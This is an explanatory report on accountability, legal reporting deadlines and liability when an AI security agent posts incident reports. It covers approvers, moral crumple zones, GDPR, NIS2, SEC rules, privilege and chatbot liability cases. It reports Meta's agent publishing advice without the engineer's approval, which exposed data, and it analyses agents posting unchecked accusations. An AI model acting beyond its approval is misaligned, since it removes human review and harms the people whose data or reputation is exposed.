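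An approver is responsible for the checks she had the time and access to make, and a reader is responsible for what she does with the report. A reader should check more carefully when an action is harder to undo and less urgent. The responder who suspended Marta's account could restore it in a minute, and waiting might have helped a thief who was using it. The manager who phoned human resources had time to ask whether anyone had checked the accusation.

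### Meta's case against the reader

Meta publicly put the responsibility for the wrong forum post on the employee who followed its advice. Spokesperson Tracy Clayton said the employee knew the answer came from a bot, because a footer labeled it as a bot's and the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* quotes Clayton as saying that the agent had only answered a question, and that the incident wouldn't have happened if the engineer had "known better, or did other checks". Futurism read this as shifting the blame to human error.

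There is a good case for Meta's view. The agent didn't change any access settings, and the employee was the last person who could have prevented the exposure. An engineer should check even a trusted colleague's advice before changing who can see sensitive data. The employee also had an explicit reminder that this advice came from a machine.

Excusing readers could also make them less careful. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,261 managers in human resources and finance reviewed documents containing deliberate errors. The researchers told some managers that the documents came from an "AI tool" and others that they came from an "AI employee". The label made no significant difference across the full sample. But among the 23% whose organisations already listed AI agents on organisational or workflow charts, managers who saw the "AI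 employee" label placed less responsibility on themselves and more on the AI, caught 16% fewer errors, and asked for additional review 44% more often. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, described this to Fortune (2026) as people "passing the buck". The result comes from a subgroup, so it needs repeating, but it supports Meta's concern that readers should feel responsible for checking.

The same experiment weakens Meta's argument about the label. Managers in both groups knew that AI had written the documents, yet the wording still affected how well some of them checked the documents. Meta's footer identified the author of the advice but not the parts that lacked evidence. Neither the footer nor the employee's reply shows whether the employee knew that the engineer hadn't approved the answer.

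Meta is probably right that a check would have prevented the incident, but that doesn't show that the reader was mainly responsible. Software that held the answer until the engineer approved it might also have prevented the incident, as might a rule requiring a second person for large changes to data access. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* says that Meta's internal report mentioned additional, unspecified issues that led to the breach. Saying that the agent only answered a question is also misleading, because the agent published the answer without the engineer's approval.

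The employee should answer for making a risky change without enough checking. The people who ran the agent and managed its permissions should answer for the unapproved post, and whoever designed the access controls may share responsibility for how much one change exposed. Meta's argument would be even weaker in an incident channel, where a responder has less time to check and may do harm by waiting.

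### The moral crumple zone

A company that puts an approver's name on every post also creates an obvious person to blame. Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, even if she had little control over what it did.

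One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early newspaper coverage blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in one critical part of the system, so operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. An approver is in a similar position if the agent writes "nothing unusual followed" and the form doesn't show that the mail log was unavailable.

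Experiments suggest that people hold a human more responsible for a team's mistake when her teammate is an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member bank lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, where it was unclear which member was at fault. They then rated the human's responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings were 7 to 14 points higher when the other team member was an AI than when it was a person, even when participants imagined themselves as the human. Participants seemed to see the AI as having less freedom to decide what it did.

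The cases were hypothetical and left the cause unclear, so detailed logs might reduce the effect. Wiles and colleagues found that some managers shifted responsibility towards the AI instead. Instincts about blame seem to depend on the situation and on how a company describes its agent, so they are a poor basis for discipline.

One reply to Elish's concern is that responsibility should follow the power to change the system. Donna Wilczek, a technology executive at the software company Basware, told ITPro that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". In her view, an executive who approves an agent's role answers for its design, while an employee who reviews its work answers only for decisions they can actually make. The NIST guidance similarly says that people need enough authority to carry out their responsibilities.

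Suppose a manager tells an approver to clear 120 drafts in an eight-hour shift, and checking each one against the logs takes 15 minutes. The approver has time to check only 32 properly, so the other 88 will go out without a proper check. If one of those 88 is false, the manager who set the workload should answer for it. If the false report was among the 32 and the approver passed it without opening the evidence, the approver should answer for it.

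Elish's account of a fatal 2018 accident in Arizona shows why both kinds of responsibility matter. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was apparently looking down. Uber's software had also disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. The driver could have watched the road more carefully, but the company was responsible for disabling the automatic braking.

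If only the person who controls the agent's settings answers for mistakes, an approver with enough time and evidence to check a report has less reason to do so. Responsibility could also keep moving up the management chain, since a security manager may not control her own staffing budget. It's more useful to ask which decisions each person could realistically have made differently.

A team should give its approvers some of the missing power by letting them reject drafts without a penalty, ask for more time and suspend a type of report that keeps going wrong. Without these powers, an approver's name on a post shows only who clicked the approve button.

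Elish expects people to blame the operator most readily just after a widely reported accident. She contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Those accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, after investigators had already blamed the manufacturer, and a newspaper blamed a computer mistake in its headline. Meta blamed its employee about a week after the incident. A company should correct a false report immediately, but it can wait to name the person at fault until it has traced the cause.

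The table shows one way to divide the decisions before an agent starts posting.

| Decision | Who answers for it | What the owner must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Which reports the agent may post without review | The manager who grants permission | Withdraw permission and assign more reviewers |
| Which instructions, data, checks and logs the agent uses | The lead of the team that runs it | Change the settings or stop the agent |
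| What to ask the agent and where to send the answer | The person who invokes it | Cancel the answer before the agent posts it |
| Whether to approve a draft | The approver | Open the evidence, reject the draft or pass it to someone else |
| Whether to act on a report | The reader who acts | Check the evidence and delay actions that can wait |
| Whether to report an employee to human resources | A named security manager | See all the evidence and have a second person check it |
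| When to suspend posts during an incident | The on-call responder | Stop the agent without asking anyone |
| How to correct a false report and whom to tell | The person leading the incident response | See who received it and have colleagues reverse their changes |
| When to change the model or disclose a defect | The vendor | Warn customers and give them the relevant logs |

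## Legal duties and records created by an automated report

A company has legal duties to regulators, courts and the people an agent writes about, however it divides responsibility internally. A post may affect when the company has to report an attack, and it leaves a record that others can later demand. These duties vary by country, so a team should have a lawyer review the agent's settings before it starts posting.

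### What starts a reporting deadline

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, requires a company to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming "aware" of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Failing to notify can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

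Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022*, a company is "aware" of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. After an alert, it may investigate briefly before the 72-hour notification period begins, but it must start investigating promptly. If it fails to act on an alert and the breach turns out to be real, the data protection authority may treat this as a failure to notify.

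The NIS2 directive covers organisations that the EU classes as "essential" or "important", in sectors such as energy, health and digital services. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to other people.

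NIS2's reporting article doesn't define "aware", but a separate regulation for certain digital businesses, including cloud and managed security providers, does so in a recital, which guides interpretation but creates no duty itself. Under the recital, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 3 Significant incidents* (2024), a provider is aware once an initial assessment has made it reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred. For these providers, an incident is significant if it could cause a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

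Under the final rule of the SEC, the US securities regulator, companies listed in the United States must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. An agent's post can't start the four days, because they run from the company's decision, not from the incident's discovery. But the company must decide "without unreasonable delay", and a post can be evidence of how long the company waited to decide.

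### A post at 02:10 on a Saturday

Suppose an agent posts "customer data was exfiltrated" at 02:10 on a Saturday. The posting service pages nobody, and the first person reads the message at 09:00 on Monday. By 11:00 she has checked the logs and confirmed that an intruder copied customer records out of the network. All three laws apply to the company, and the theft is a significant incident under NIS2.

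| Duty | Due if the company was aware at 02:10 on Saturday | Due if it became aware at 11:00 on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 early warning | Sunday, 02:10 | Tuesday, 11:00 |
| NIS2 notification | Tuesday, 02:10 | Thursday, 11:00 |
| GDPR notification | Tuesday, 02:10 | Thursday, 11:00 |

The EU's general rules on counting time may extend a period that runs over a weekend, but a company shouldn't plan on it.

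The lengths of these periods are settled law, but it's less clear which column applies, because neither the GDPR nor the board's guidelines address whether a company can become aware through a report that no person has read. The guidelines mention software that analyses logs, but they treat its output as alerts that the company should pass up to management. On that view, the post is an alert, and the company became aware on Monday after a person checked it.

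A regulator could answer that the agent had already done the checking, because it searched the logs and reached a conclusion much as an analyst would during the short investigation that the guidelines allow. If the company closes alerts every day based only on the agent's findings, it may also struggle to argue that the agent's warnings are too unreliable to make it aware of anything.

The agent's measured accuracy could also affect whether its alarm amounts to reasonable certainty. In the earlier example, the same agent's alarms were right 16% of the time with one mix of alerts and 91% with another. The first figure is clearly too low, but the second might be enough. A company that has run a shadow trial can at least show which figure is closer to its own.

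The Saturday reading is stronger if an outside provider runs the agent. A provider that handles personal data for a company must tell the company without undue delay when it discovers a breach of that data. Under the board's guidelines, the company counts as aware once the provider has informed it. If the provider's agent posts the warning in a shared channel, the provider could argue that it informed the company at 02:10, even though everyone at the company was asleep. The contract should therefore name a telephone number or monitored address for breach notices and state whether a chat message counts.

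Wyrick Robbins' *5 key takeaways from the EDPB’s final guidelines* warns companies that they probably can't delay the start of the 72-hour limit while they investigate and assess the risk. A court could disagree with the law firm's reading of the EDPB's guidance or with the guidance itself.

Even if the Monday reading is right, nobody looked at the warning for almost 55 hours. An unread draft awaiting approval would have left the company with much the same legal problem. Under the guidelines, information about every security event should reach a person responsible for deciding whether a breach has occurred. A posting service can page that person whenever a draft mentions stolen or exposed personal data.

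On Monday, the company should send the NIS2 warning at once and explain when it first received the post. The warning doesn't need to be a complete account. The GDPR lets companies provide details in phases, and the board says there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. Under NIS2, notifying an authority doesn't in itself increase a company's liability, but including false or grossly inaccurate information is a serious infringement. The company can report a suspected theft while checks continue, but it shouldn't paste the agent's sentence into a notification until someone has checked it.

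If the company decides on Tuesday that the theft is material, the US disclosure is due the following Monday, provided there is no public holiday. The SEC says that when someone has taken large quantities of particularly important data, a company may know enough to decide before its investigation has established the full extent of the theft. Changing the response procedure to delay a decision about an incident in progress counts as unreasonable delay. A team that adopted an approval step months earlier to catch errors is unlikely to break this rule, but one that added the step on Monday to delay the news would break it.

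### Proposed changes to the deadlines

The EU may soon relax the GDPR's rule. On 21 October 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, backed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for breaches likely to create a high risk to people, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its position. Until a new law takes effect, companies have 72 hours.

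That proposal would not change the NIS2 deadlines, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026). The European Commission proposed separate amendments to NIS2 in January 2026. It hopes for political agreement by early 2027, and member states would then have a year to put the changes into national law, according to McDermott's *New EU cybersecurity package* (2026).

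In the United States, banking groups have asked the SEC to abolish its four-day disclosure rule. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) includes responses from manufacturers and consumer groups. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) reports that the SEC is also reviewing its main rules on non-financial disclosure line by line. The four-day rule belongs to a different form, so a change to one need not affect the other.

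Another US rule will give larger companies in 16 critical sectors 72 hours to report a substantial incident to the government's cybersecurity agency, counted from when they "reasonably believe" it has occurred. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Reasonable belief is arguably a lower bar than the GDPR's reasonable certainty, so an agent's report could matter sooner under this rule.

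### Keeping posts and handing them over

The GDPR requires companies to document every personal data breach, including those they don't have to report, and the data protection authority may ask for the records. A team should therefore keep reports about a breach, along with the checks and corrections that followed, but it doesn't have to keep every chat message. The GDPR also bars companies from keeping personal data for longer than they need it, so the team can set an ordinary deletion period for routine reports.

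In the United States, a company must preserve relevant records, including chat messages, once it reasonably expects litigation, and a court can penalise it for losing electronic records. After Epic Games sued Google, Google let employees keep using chats that were automatically deleted after 24 hours. A federal judge found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve evidence, and later told jurors they could infer that the missing messages would have hurt its case.

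The agent's post is in the chat system, but the draft, the searches behind it and the second model's comments may be on other servers, some of which belong to the vendor. Someone therefore has to be able to suspend deletion in several places at once. If a company saves only the post, it may be unable to show later that the agent had misread a log.

The other side in a US civil case can generally demand any record that is relevant and proportionate to the dispute, unless privilege protects it. In the Saturday example, customers suing over the theft would probably ask for the 02:10 post and for proof of when someone first read it. They could also demand rejected drafts. If an approver rejected a correct warning, the draft and her reason for rejecting it would be valuable evidence. The same records would protect an approver who had a good reason for rejecting a draft, so the risk of disclosure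 is not a reason to keep fewer of them.

Lawyers who handle breaches commonly advise responders to record what they observed and leave legal conclusions out of the chat. "Breach" has a legal definition, and an agent that posts "customer data was exfiltrated" is asserting that data left, that it belonged to customers and that someone took it deliberately. A more careful post might be: "Between 01:31 and 01:58, the customer database server sent 4.2 GB to an outside address that it had not contacted before. The agent has not established what the files contained." This version is also more useful to responders because it identifies which server to isolate and what they still have to find out.

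If the agent's instructions ban every alarming word, on-call staff may mistake an urgent post for a routine notice and not respond. The severity field and the page can convey the urgency, while the text keeps to what the logs record.

### Legal privilege

US law recognises two main protections against disclosure. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. A routine report about an alert is unlikely to qualify for either, even if a lawyer has been invited to the channel, because the agent writes it to help responders and would have written it even if nobody expected a lawsuit.

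Courts have refused to protect from disclosure documents that had a better claim to protection than an automated report does. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, the bank's outside lawyers arranged for the security firm Mandiant to investigate. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing it. The court found that the bank would have needed a similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit.

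In February 2026, a federal judge in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered documents a fraud defendant had produced with Anthropic's Claude. The defendant had used Claude without instructions from a lawyer, and Claude's terms of use gave little reason to expect confidentiality. The judge suggested that the answer might differ if lawyers had directed the work. The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to order a plaintiff without a lawyer to hand over ChatGPT exchanges, because the plaintiff had used them to prepare the lawsuit.

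Neither case involved a security agent, but both judges considered why the person had used the AI. If a company wants a protected analysis, its lawyers should commission it separately, keep it in a restricted workspace and use it for legal advice. The opposing party will probably still be able to obtain the agent's ordinary posts. Privilege protects only the communication, so even if the company's claim succeeded, it would still have to disclose the underlying logs.

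### Whether the EU AI Act requires human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists the uses that qualify, including critical infrastructure and employment (Legance, *What’s at stake with the Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

The entry for critical infrastructure covers safety components, such as a system that monitors water pressure. Under Recital 55 of the Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components. An agent that only investigates security alerts will therefore normally fall outside this entry, even at a power company. The recital wouldn't cover an agent that also controlled physical equipment.

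The employment entry is more of a risk. It includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, or to make decisions about promotion and dismissal. An agent that examines Marta's login because a rule fired has a different purpose. If the company starts using the agent to rank employees by how suspicious they seem, that use is much closer to what the entry covers. A company that gives an existing system a new high-risk purpose can also take on the legal duties of the system's provider.

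These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council both supported postponing them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI*. They provisionally agreed on new dates in May 2026, and the EU adopted the AI part of the package on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. A company with a high-risk system should confirm its date in the published law.

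Even for a high-risk agent, the Act wouldn't generally require a person to approve each post. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Only certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, require two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it. A company could therefore comply while letting an agent post directly, if someone competent was watching and had the power to switch it off.

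### Reports that name an employee

According to the board's guidelines, a log entry can be personal data about the person whose activity it records. So when an agent writes about Marta's login, the company is processing her data and needs a legal ground. Protecting the network will usually provide one. The company must also keep the data accurate and use no more of it than the purpose requires, which is another reason to leave her name and hotel out of the channel. Marta can ask for a copy of her data, which could include the agent's reports, and can have false statements corrected. She works in Leeds, but the UK's version of the GDPR gives her the same basic rights.

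A post can itself be a personal data breach. The GDPR's definition includes the accidental disclosure of personal data to people not authorised to see it, and the guidelines list damage to reputation among the possible harms. If an agent accuses Marta of theft in a channel shared with a supplier, the company may have to assess the post as a breach and consider notifying the authority.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A report isn't such a decision if a manager really considers it. But in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a company that suspended everyone its agent flagged as malicious might fall under this rule, even if a manager signed each suspension.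 CMS's *The EU’s digital omnibus* says the pending EU reforms would clarify the rule, and the UK has already relaxed its own version.

Under UK employment law, an employer that dismisses someone for misconduct normally needs an honest belief in the person's guilt, reasonable grounds for it and a reasonable investigation. An agent's unchecked statement would be a poor basis for any of these. In the pension example, the employer would need to see the logs and hear Marta's explanation, which would have cleared her. In Germany, the works council, which represents employees, has a say before a company introduces technology capable of monitoring their behaviour or performance. This can include a security agent even if nobody intends to use it for monitoring.

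### Liability for a false statement

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024). A customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, but another page on the same website said they couldn't. Air Canada argued before a British Columbia tribunal that the customer should have checked that page and, in the tribunal's account, suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer about C$812, including fees and interest.

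A small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning fits a post that customers read. If an agent writes "no customer data affected" in a shared channel and a customer therefore doesn't change its passwords, the customer can argue that it reasonably relied on the company's own statement, and the company could not blame the agent.

Courts have since ruled both for and against AI companies over false statements about people and organisations. In May 2025, a court in Georgia dismissed a defamation claim against OpenAI by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an accused embezzler. The journalist who received the answer had seen warnings about errors and soon found that the answer was false. The court concluded that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken it as fact. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg provisionally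 barred xAI from spreading a false claim by its chatbot Grok about a campaign group's funding, and treated the claim as xAI's own.

An employer that deploys a security agent is in a weaker position than OpenAI was in the Walters case, because the employer posts reports for people to believe and act on, as the responder does when suspending Marta's account. Many legal systems protect honest workplace messages between people who need the information, but that defence gets weaker as the audience grows. A daily summary for 60 people is harder to defend than a private message to the on-call responder.

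Vendors can also face claims directly. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant's discrimination case against Workday to continue, on the theory that the company's screening software had acted as the employers' agent. The judge did not decide whether discrimination had occurred. The ruling suggests that a vendor may face more risk when its product makes judgments for the customer than when it only stores data.

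The contract between a vendor and its customer usually decides who pays for the agent's mistakes. Software contracts commonly disclaim the accuracy of AI output and limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees. If a company pays $60,000 a year under such a contract and a wrong dismissal lets an attack cause $2 million in damage, it can recover at most 3% of its loss. Some vendors, including AWS, also tell customers to verify the agent's output. A customer that lets the agent post directly should ask whether this breaks the contract, because the vendor will raise it after an expensive mistake.

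A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for a higher liability limit for data breaches, a deadline in hours for breach notices and written confirmation that the contract permits direct posting. It can't transfer the duties it owes to regulators. A provider may send a GDPR notification on a company's behalf, but under the board's guidelines, legal responsibility stays with the company. Under NIS2, member states must be able to hold the people who run an essential organisation personally liable if they breach their duty to ensure that it complies.
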